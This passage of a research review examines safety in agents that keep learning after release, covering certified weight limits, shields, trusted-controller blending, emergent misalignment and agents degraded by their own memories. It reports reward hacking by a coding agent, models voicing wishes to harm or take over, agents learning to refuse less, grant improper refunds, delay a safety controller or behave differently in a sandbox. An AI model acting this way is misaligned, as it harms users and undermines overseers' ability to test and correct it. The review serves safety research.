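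They did not test a frozen policy with memory. The walking robots inferred friction and load from their recent movement without changing any weights. A pendulum controller trained across many levels of rust might do the same, but it would still fail once the rust exceeded the levels in its training.

### Do the premises hold in practice?

The claim that the world exceeds the agent is plausible for coding and city traffic. But a policy can be good enough without being the best possible. Behdin and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, which lets an agent that stays close enough to one policy count as having stopped learning. If further learning would raise a robot arm's success rate from 99.8% to 99.9%, the gain might not justify repeating its safety tests.

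Lyft's case is strong evidence that conditions change, but weaker evidence that learning has to continue. Its switchback experiment compared the new system with a method that ignored drivers' future earnings. Some of the benefit may have come from accounting for those earnings, which a system with fixed driver values could also do. Behdin and colleagues attribute the gains to online adaptation, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. Cursor's figures for Tab have the same limitation, because they compare a new model with an old one rather than a continual learner with a frozen copy.

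The premise about reward is the most doubtful. Behdin and colleagues list click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback. Composer's reward hacks show that a signal Cursor can record reliably may still be a bad target. Throwing away broken calls probably did little damage before Composer learned to make them, but afterwards it protected bad behaviour. A reward that is a good target for one policy can therefore be a bad target for a later one. The pendulum experiment avoids this problem because the simulator calculates the reward directly from the rod's position and speed and the torque.

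Behdin and colleagues accept that a faulty sensor can corrupt the reward. Their restriction to trustworthy rewards is fair, but someone has to keep checking the reward for as long as the agent keeps learning, not just once before release.

### Loss of plasticity

The argument also assumes that an agent can keep learning. Deep networks can gradually lose this ability, which is called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard deep learning methods eventually learned no better than a shallow network when trained on a long series of new tasks. One cause is that some units stop responding to any input, so training no longer changes them. The researchers preserved plasticity by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units.

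A network that has lost plasticity may keep its old skills but fail to learn new ones, unlike in catastrophic forgetting, where new training destroys old skills. If a service must adapt to stay safe, loss of plasticity could go unnoticed until conditions change.

Neither the pendulum nor Lyft is a good test of this risk. Both use a weighted sum of fixed features instead of a deep network, so they have no hidden units that could stop responding. Composer is a deep network, but Cursor has not trained one copy indefinitely. It built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, and started from the same model again for Composer 2.5. Starting again restores the ability to learn, but each new version then needs testing from the beginning.

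### Periodic retraining as an alternative

A developer can instead freeze the policy, wait until performance declines, then retrain and test it. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is also a learning rule, but they object that people usually decide when and how to retrain, which limits the agent to what those people know. They want the agent to make these decisions itself.

The difference is smaller in practice. Composer's weights stay fixed while Cursor collects data, and each new version has to pass tests before release. This is periodic retraining at very short intervals. For safety, it matters more whether anyone tests an update before it reaches users than whether a person or a program starts it.

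A simple model shows how long the period should be. Suppose a frozen policy loses k points of performance a day, and each round of retraining and testing costs as much as losing c points for one day. With T days between releases, the average daily cost is

kT/2 + c/T

This is lowest when T = √(2c/k). If k is 0.1 and c is 5, the best interval between releases is ten days. If conditions changed 100 times as fast, it would be one day. Lyft's market can change within hours, while a switchback experiment takes weeks, so the company can't run a full experiment on every update. The developer of a robot arm whose joints wear over months has time to test each update before releasing it.

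Behdin and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring performance and safety constraints and keeping a fallback policy ready, which would help with either approach. But they also advise developers to treat saved copies of a model as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". This seems unwise for systems that can cause serious harm, because developers need identifiable versions to compare updates, investigate accidents and restore an earlier policy.

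### The safety objection

Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that a frozen policy also becomes riskier as the world changes. They cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety. They add that continual learning could help an agent adjust to new safety rules without training a new model from scratch.

That literature shows that many people consider the problem important, but it doesn't show that they have solved it. Most of the research relies on assumptions that a deployed service may not meet, and most updates still come without a proof of safety.

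A frozen policy fails when the world changes from the conditions it was tested in, so engineers can monitor those conditions and withdraw the policy when they change. A continual learner can also fail while the world stays the same, as Composer did when its reward favoured asking questions over making edits. Cursor could correct this because the mistake produced thousands of harmless examples. Behdin and colleagues warn of rare events with very bad outcomes. An agent that has never seen such an event may treat it as impossible, so learning from experience gives little protection against the first one.

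## Policy updates with a proof that safety is kept

Cursor tests each new version of its coding agent before release, but the tests can miss bad habits they don't trigger. Before an agent learns anything new, some researchers try to prove that no update can undo a particular safe behaviour. Others let the agent learn freely and check its actions while it operates. In this section, a sample is one step in which the agent acts and observes the result.

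### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network uses many of the same weights in different situations. Training on a new task changes the weights to raise the new reward, even if the old task depends on them. The new data contain no examples of the old task, so nothing corrects the damage. This process, called catastrophic forgetting, can make an agent lose precautions as well as skills.

A common remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old task, then adds a penalty when training on the new one:

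(k/2) × [F₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + F₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …]

Here w* is a weight's old value, F is its estimated importance and k sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, but a large enough reward can still move any weight away from it.

Reducing forgetting does not necessarily make an agent safer. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested one version of EWC that raised reward and reduced forgetting but did not maintain the safety constraints. A safety-aware version balanced forgetting and safety better but completed fewer tasks in one environment. The review *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes more encouraging experiments on real robots. Combining safe reinforcement learning with a penalty on changes to important weights reduced forgetting and controlled average safety costs under the tested conditions.

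### How SafeAdapt limits the weights

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, replace the penalty with a hard limit. Their method, SafeAdapt, has three stages:

1. The designer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step. The program uses this rule to list every safety-critical state, meaning one with at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions available there.
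2. The program gives each weight an interval around its current value. It makes the intervals as wide as it can while still proving that the policy would choose a safe action in every listed state.
3. The agent trains on the new task. After each update, the program moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

Anisimov and colleagues call the region from the second stage a Rashomon set, which they define as a region of weights in which every policy is safe for a given task. (Elsewhere, the term usually means a set of different models that perform about equally well.)

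Because the region contains too many policies to test one by one, the program carries the intervals through the network, layer by layer, to bound the score that each action could receive anywhere in the region. It then checks whether the combined probability of a state's M safe actions exceeds M/(1 + M). If it does, the most probable action must be safe. With two safe actions, for example, the threshold is two thirds. If their combined probability exceeds that, at least one of them has a probability above one third, while every unsafe action has a probability below one third.

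This condition is stricter than necessary. A policy that gives 25% probability to the only safe action and 18.75% to each of four unsafe ones would choose the safe action, since it is the most probable. The policy still fails the test because the threshold is 50%.

### An update with two weights

Suppose a robot on a frozen lake stands beside a hole. It can go right, which is safe, or down, into the hole. The score for going right is the weight w₁ = 3, the score for going down is the weight w₂ = 1, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. If each weight can move by up to 0.9, w₁ stays between 2.1 and 3.9, and w₂ stays between 0.1 and 1.9. Even in the worst case, right scores 2.1 and down scores 1.9, so every policy in this region of weights goes right.

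The robot now trains on a second lake, where the hole is in a different place and going down earns a reward. An unrestricted update would set w₁ to 2.6 and w₂ to 2.9. With these values, the robot would fall into the hole when it returned to the first lake. SafeAdapt moves w₂ back to 1.9 and leaves w₁ at 2.6, so the robot still goes right.

With EWC, whether the robot stays safe depends on the size of the reward. Suppose w₁ stays at 3, k and F are both 1, and the reward rises by g for each unit of w₂. Training then stops where the slope of the penalty, w₂ − 1, equals g. The robot stays safe when g is 1, because w₂ settles at 2, but it falls in when g is 3, because w₂ settles at 4.

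SafeAdapt's limit holds however large the reward is, but it excludes some safe policies. For example, a robot with w₁ = 4.5 and w₂ = 2.5 would safely go right, but both weights are outside their intervals. If going down is the only way to the goal on the second lake, a robot with only these two weights can never learn to reach the goal under the limit. A larger network that receives a label for the current lake can avoid this problem, because changing its other weights can then change its choice on the second lake alone.

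### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode ends if it falls into a hole. The second task moves the holes, and the agent receives a label identifying the current task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent earns 1 for each safe apple and loses 1 for each poisoned apple. The second task moves the apples, and the agent receives no task label.

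Each agent first learned the old task and then trained on the new one for at most 50,000 samples in Frozen Lake and 20,000 in Poisoned Apple. The table gives averages over ten training runs. "Critical states" is the share of safety-critical states in which the agent's preferred action was safe.

| Method | Critical states, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
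|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen Lake, 4 × 4** | | | | |
| No update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted update | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| **Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5** | | | | |
| No update | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Unrestricted update | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

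In Frozen Lake, unrestricted updating left the agent safe in 88% of critical states but in only 10% of episodes, because one wrong choice on its usual route was enough to make it fall in every time. In Poisoned Apple, agents updated without restrictions or with EWC also forgot some precautions, but their usual routes avoided the states where those precautions mattered, so a tester who watched only complete episodes would have found no fault. The fault could have appeared if the agent had started from another square, whereas SafeAdapt's proof covers every starting position.

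SafeAdapt did not preserve the agent's skill on the old Poisoned Apple task, where its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted updating. On an 8 × 8 lake, it stayed safe on the old task but reached the new goal in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other two methods. That gap is about one failed training run, so it is only weak evidence that the restriction hinders learning the new task more in larger worlds.

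### What the certificate covers

The proof applies to the learning rule itself, since it holds after every update, whatever the agent experiences. It covers the agent's preferred action in the listed states of the old task, so an agent that samples actions according to their probabilities, as many do while learning, could still choose an unsafe one.

The certificate does not cover the new task, so the agent can fall through the second lake's ice any number of times during training and may still do so afterwards. The certificate also does not cover hazards that the designer's rule omits, such as a crack that opens later, and it holds only if the agent knows its position. If a faulty sensor places the agent one square to the left of where it actually stands, the agent will choose an action that is safe from that square but may take it into a hole from its true position.

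Anisimov and colleagues' proof also requires a finite list of states. For a walking robot with 12 joints, dividing each joint's range into just ten steps gives 10¹² combinations of joint positions. Large networks are also harder to certify, because the calculated score intervals become looser with each layer and the program can certify only a smaller region. The Frozen Lake policy had only roughly 5,600 weights.

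The experiments include only one change of task. A designer who certified several tasks in turn would have to keep the weights inside the certified region for every task at once, so each new certificate could shrink the set of weights the agent can learn but never enlarge it.

SafeAdapt builds on *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), which applied certified regions of weights to continual learning and to fine-tuning large pretrained models. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attaches a proof to each change in the model of the environment instead of limiting the policy's weights.

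### One unsafe action meets a shield

A shield checks a learner's actions at runtime without changing its weights. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. In both cases, the proof remains valid when the learner's weights change because it covers the shield.

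Suppose a warehouse robot chooses an action ten times a second and is driving towards a pallet at 2 metres per second. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. The shield checks each action the learner chooses before the robot carries it out.

1. At 2.3 metres from the pallet, the policy proposes to keep going. The robot will be 2.1 metres away at its next decision and will still be able to stop, so the shield allows the action.
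2. At 2.1 metres, the policy again proposes to keep going. The shield calculates that the robot would then be 1.9 metres away, too close to stop.
3. The shield blocks the proposal and sends a command to brake.
4. The robot stops 10 centimetres from the pallet.

The shield has to act two metres before the collision because it can't prevent the collision any later. SafeAdapt's labels cover only one step ahead, so Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving them from a shield to account for hazards that take longer to develop.

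A shield in front of the learner would remove "keep going" from the options and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If the policy gave 60% to keeping going, 30% to braking and 10% to turning into another aisle, braking would rise to 75% and turning to 25%. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), a default policy takes over if no action passes the shield's check.

### What the designer has to know

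The shield's calculation depends on how hard the robot can brake and how the obstacle moves. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop, so the shield would act too late. If the obstacle is instead a worker walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the worker covers 2 metres while the robot stops, so the shield would have to brake when they are 4 metres apart.

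Alshiekh and colleagues do not require a complete model of the environment, but the model must allow for everything the real environment might do, which makes the shield cautious. For example, if the designer assumes that any worker may run at the robot at any moment, the robot will hardly move in a busy aisle.

Some shields allow a small risk instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that calculates the risk of every action before training and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. In a grid world with slippery ground beside lava, shielded agents had few accidents. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

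Looking further ahead takes more computing. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates risks during play in a two-player version of the game Snake. Calculating risks up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps and could reach minutes at nearly 30. An agent trained and tested with the shield won 96 of 100 test games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without one.

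A shield needs more knowledge of the environment's behavior than SafeAdapt does, but it can also protect the agent during learning and on the new task, if its model fits that task too.

### When the learner leans on the guard

A shield can prevent an agent from learning why an action is dangerous. If the robot proposes to drive into a pallet and the shield brakes, the robot never experiences the collision. Unless the reward penalizes the intervention, the policy may keep proposing the same action. Anisimov and colleagues warn that a shield can therefore hide catastrophic forgetting.

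*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) examined the effect of removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. The agents still performed better than agents that had never had a shield, because it had helped them find rewards early, but they no longer had its safety guarantee. Removing the shield gradually still allowed some violations, but considerably fewer than training without a shield.

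The Snake researchers tried penalising the agent for each action that the shield blocked, so that it could learn which actions were unsafe without crashing. With one risk threshold, these agents earned slightly more reward in training than shielded agents that weren't penalised for blocked actions.

Dependence on a guard matters most if the guard can fail. Suppose a guard fails to stop one in every 1,000 dangerous actions. If the policy proposes a dangerous action once every 1,000 hours, one gets through about every million hours. If an update makes the policy propose ten an hour, one gets through about every 100 hours, even though the guard has not changed. An assessor should therefore record how often the guard intervenes and treat a rise after an update as a sign that the policy has forgotten something.

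### Switching to a trusted controller, or blending with it

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse. The complex controller operates the machine while the machine's state stays inside a region from which the simple controller can recover it. The simple controller takes over when the state nears the edge of that region. Engineers can calculate the region with a Lyapunov function, as they do for adaptive flight controllers.

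Abrupt switching can disrupt learning. Once the trusted controller takes over, the machine moves the same way whatever the learner proposes, so the learner can't tell which proposals are better. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated cart and pole in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. The trusted controller pulled the cart to the centre, while the learner earned its reward at a target 10 or 20 centimetres away. Interventions became less frequent at first but levelled off after about 20,000 samples, so the learner kept relying on the trusted controller.

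Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two actions:

action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 at the centre of the safe region and 0 at its edge:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

The trusted controller has no influence at the centre and full control at the edge. The blend also reduces random exploration as the machine approaches the edge. The agent learns the value of p, between 1 and 25, which determines how early the trusted controller's influence, λ, grows. Halfway to the edge, λ is 0.38 if p is 1 but almost zero if p is 25. An agent can therefore learn to delay the trusted controller's influence, and p did rise when the two controllers' goals conflicted. An assessor would have to track p along with the policy.

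Cao and colleagues also varied how much of the safe region they held in reserve. A larger reserve makes the trusted controller take over earlier. The table shows average returns and safety violations over five runs in two simulated tasks, flying a quadrotor to a target and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground.

| Reserve | Method | Quadrotor return | Quadrotor violations | Walking return | Walking violations |
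|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simplex | 143 | 53.6 | 1,559 | 1.4 |
| 0 | AutoSafe | 498 | 1.0 | 3,485 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Simplex | 18 | 50.0 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | AutoSafe | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Simplex | 23 | 0 | 1,970 | 0 |
| 0.75 | AutoSafe | 694 | 0 | 1,479 | 0 |

Blending clearly helped the quadrotor. For the walking robot, AutoSafe reached zero violations only with a reserve that cut its return by more than 40%, and with the largest reserve shown here, Simplex had a higher return. The violations also show the limits of the certificate. Engineers calculated the safe region from a simplified linear model, and the trusted controller should have prevented every violation if that model had covered the machine's real behaviour.

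The researchers also ran AutoSafe on a real cart and pole. A small onboard computer controlled the cart 50 times a second, while a workstation periodically sent it updated weights. Over three runs, the cart improved at its task and relied less on the trusted controller.

### Plans for agents that verify while they learn

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings and check it continuously. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

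Its example is a warehouse robot that has trained mainly in one corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe but contains no data on the forklifts there. A separate program, the verifier, would mark the route as uncertified until the robot gathered more data. If traffic patterns changed and the safety margin shrank, the verifier would reject risky policy updates.

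Existing theory supports part of this plan. In safe policy improvement, a program keeps every model of the environment that is consistent with the data so far, and accepts a new policy only if it can show that the policy is an improvement under all of them. The method works on stored data in small environments with finitely many states, but it needs a lot of data and does not scale to general environments. Delgrange cites recent work that extends the theorems to deep networks but does not yet provide a practical algorithm in which the agent uses its model to act.

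The plan for unfamiliar places is at an earlier stage. A language model would write a small program describing how the new surroundings behave, the verifier would check it against the safety specification, and the language model would correct any errors. Delgrange acknowledges that these programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow and that errors may accumulate. Even a flawless check would show only that the program satisfies the specification, so showing that the robot is safe would also require evidence that the program matches the warehouse.

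In the same plan, the language model also revises the specification when a blocked corridor makes part of it impossible to satisfy. An agent could then pass every check because the revision weakened its requirements. A designer could prevent this by letting the language model rewrite the delivery route but not the rule against collisions.

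## Language agents that keep learning after release

A shield can protect a warehouse robot because its designer can define a collision. A language agent that answers customers, writes code and issues refunds receives requests that nobody listed in advance, so its developers rely mainly on tests. After release, users' requests can change how the agent behaves. In this section, a sample is one experience the agent learns from, either a training example or a completed task.

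### Learning in a session, in a store and in the weights

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the agent keeps what it has learned:

- Within a session, the agent learns from the text of the conversation so far, as frontier models do when they work out an unfamiliar game. The learning ends with the session.
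- With an external store, the agent saves notes, past cases or instructions for recurring tasks, and retrieves them in later sessions. Its weights stay fixed.
- With learning in the weights, experience after release changes the network itself.

They describe the agent by an internal state z, which includes everything that experience can change. The agent draws its answer to a request x from a probability distribution

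p(answer | z, x)

A frozen agent's z never changes, so the same request always produces the same probabilities over possible answers. If the agent keeps learning, its z depends on its history, and two customers who ask the same question can get different answers from what the company sells as one product.

The first two levels are widely used. Chatbots such as ChatGPT remember users between sessions, and many coding agents keep files of notes. Learning in the weights is still mainly a research topic. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) observed that the field largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing the model's context. Cursor retrains its coding agent every few hours, which raises many of the same problems, but Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition does not cover this because it excludes new versions that a company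 releases.

The level at which an agent learns affects how easily a developer can undo a mistake. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but the agent then loses everything it has learned since.

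### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. When asked unrelated questions, the model then said that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although the data used for this training contained only code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers and users want.

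The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code in general is not the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another control, in which presenting the same vulnerable code as educational material removed most of the effect. A developer who screens an agent's experience for harmful content therefore also has to consider the context in which that content appears.

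Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each on 5,400 examples. They then gave each model 240 unfinished sentences and had another model score its completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One of the sentences was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would threaten the person with a gun.

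GPT-4o again became misaligned, and its rate of deceptive answers rose by 23.1 percentage points. Most of the open models did not become misaligned. The table shows how much lower each listed model scored after insecure training than after secure training, in two runs with different random seeds. The seven models not listed showed no significant effect in either run.

| Model | Parameters | Drop in score, first run | Drop in score, second run |
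|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs. Three others showed it in just one, even though both runs used the same training data. An estimate of the risk based on a single training run can therefore be wrong.

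Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 training sets and found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. It also found that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide a large change in one behaviour, and that deception rose especially consistently.

### Stopping early, and training back

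In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment appeared after the models had learned most of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 training steps, or about 1,000 examples, and its alignment had not yet measurably declined. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before misalignment appeared. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from training for too long and can be avoided by stopping earlier.

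This advice is useful to a developer who trains one version and then stops. An agent that learns from its work has no final training step, so it would need a rule for when it has learned enough from a given kind of task. Stopping early also does not always remove the problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein used hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

A repair to a misaligned model can look permanent because of an irrelevant feature of the data, such as the length of the answers. Other researchers had reported that a little good training quickly repairs a misaligned model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to restore the model, and the second round of bad advice seemed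 to have no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Their study covers one base model.

### Eight examples in a conversation

Harmful examples can also change a model's behaviour without training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of harmful advice into a model's context and then asked it unrelated questions. When the examples appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned in the financial domain and 33.8% in the sports domain. When the same text appeared as documents, the rates were 0.7% and 1.0%. Each rate comes from 640 answers across ten sets of examples.

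The ability to learn a task from a few examples makes these models useful, but here it also let them learn a bad habit from eight samples rather than 5,400. The effect depends on the subject of the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which medical and security examples in the context produced misalignment in 2% to 17% of answers, while insecure code produced none.

### Misevolution in weights and memory

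In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers choose the harmful data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents that generate or collect their own experience, and uses the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that result from that experience.

Some of the agents learned by changing their weights. One family of models learned by solving coding problems it had invented. Over 200 training steps, the models' rate of safe responses on a standard test gradually declined, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. These losses resemble the catastrophic forgetting seen in smaller networks.

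Other agents kept their weights fixed and built up memories. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. With these saved strategies, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

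*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how such changes can happen. The agent saves cases that received good feedback and later retrieves those that resemble its current task. A shortcut that was once praised can then guide decisions in cases where it does harm. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, a medical agent's memory showed that reassurance had received good ratings, and the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply.

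That test was one of 40 in which Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. They never chose it without the memories, so the memories caused the change. But the researchers designed the memories to tempt the models, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary use would produce such a memory.

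They also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. The models that changed their weights had declined gradually, which gives a monitor time to notice, but a single memory can change an agent's behaviour between one test and the next. However, each test used only ten questions, so this run shows that a sudden change is possible but not how common it is.

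Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### Tools and workflows

Agents can also write tools, save them and reuse them. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, in which a tool created for the first task could be reused on the second. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive, then reuse it on a malicious archive that could overwrite system files. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Sometimes the tool was insecure, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a necessary check.

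In another test, the researchers inserted malicious code into software projects from the internet and had agents consider adopting them. The best model refused only 7.28% of the projects, but it refused 69% when asked to assess each project's safety first.

These results are weaker evidence about learning than the memory results, because a model that cannot recognise malicious code already has that weakness at release, and the tool experiments did not compare agents that reuse tools with agents that write a new one each time. The results do show how an agent that saves a tool containing a mistake can repeat that mistake whenever it reuses the tool.

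A program that optimised the sequence of steps for coding tasks unexpectedly reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. It produced a seemingly harmless sequence that generated three solutions and combined them. The combining step selected for detailed solutions, which were often the most damaging ones when the request was harmful.

### What a release test still describes

Oxford Martin AIGI gives the example of a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights from users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason for asking, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less. This happens without any attack, and each update may look like an improvement, but the original test results no longer show which requests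 the assistant will refuse.

The release test still applies to the agent each user starts with, but the agents diverge after that. Suppose a million users each have an agent with its own memory, which changes daily. Running 300 trials without a failure is enough to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, but doing this for every agent after each day's changes would take 300 million trials a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this is infeasible.

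Developers usually tune their monitors to the version of the agent they tested, so monitoring can also become less accurate as the agent learns after release. The monitor may miss a new way of doing harm that the agent has found, or keep raising false alarms about a risky task that the agent has learned to handle safely.

### Testing the path

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study how an agent's behaviour changes with experience, which they call its trajectory. Before release, the agent would learn in a sandbox, a controlled environment with simulated users and tasks. In the simplest test, evaluators fix the sequence of tasks to try particular conditions or attacks. They can also let simulated users react to what the agent does, or let the agent choose its next task. At intervals, the evaluators would switch off the agent's learning and test its abilities and tendencies.

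Switching off learning during a test matters because the agent could otherwise learn from the test. Evaluators can test a copy, discard it and let the original continue.

Suppose evaluators run 100 copies of an agent through 100 tasks each and test each copy 300 times after every ten tasks, for a total of 100 × 10 × 300 = 300,000 tests. If no copy turns unsafe, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of agents would do so under the same conditions. This claim covers the learning rule, but only for the first 100 tasks and for users like the simulated ones. A sandbox that stopped after 50 rounds would have missed the collapse of Shao and colleagues' customer service agent. An agent that recognised the sandbox might also behave differently there.

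Comparing the agent with a frozen copy of itself would separate what it learned from what it could already do. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents Continual Learning Bench, which does this for task performance. The same approach would answer the question that the tool experiments left open.

### Forecasting the next change

After release, a monitor would forecast how each agent's behaviour will change. Evaluators would train the monitor on the sandbox records, where each example contains an agent's state, the experiences that followed and the behaviour measured afterwards. For example, the monitor might estimate a 10% chance that an agent will start granting improper refunds within its next 20 tasks. If the monitor is well calibrated, this will happen in about 10% of the cases where it gives that estimate.

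Some evidence suggests that such forecasts are possible. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before training it on narrow harmful data. This activity partly predicted how aligned the model's answers to those questions would be after the training. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates within a session. Neither result covers months of varied work.

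Oxford Martin AIGI suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, which could reveal damage before behaviour changes, but the tools for this are immature. Earlier research suggested that models misaligned by different training data share an internal pattern, or direction, that researchers could remove. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment that took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. Rao and colleagues also found that previously reported internal signs of misalignment did not consistently match behaviour. An internal check that works for one kind of experience may therefore give misleading results for another.

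### Small differences that grow

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could cause even a well-designed sandbox to fail, one of which is sensitivity to small differences. This sensitivity also limits weather forecasts. Even if forecasters know the equations, tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless.

An invented agent shows how this works. Let x be the share of tasks on which it acts without asking the user first. Moderate boldness earns praise, so the agent becomes bolder, but extreme boldness causes trouble, so it becomes timid. Suppose that after each session the share changes by the rule

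x ← 4x(1 − x)

The table follows two copies that start almost identically.

| Sessions | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.512 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.358 | 0.137 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.997 |

After ten sessions, one copy acts without asking on 30% of tasks, and the other does so on nearly all of them. The process involves no randomness, and the evaluator knows the rule exactly.

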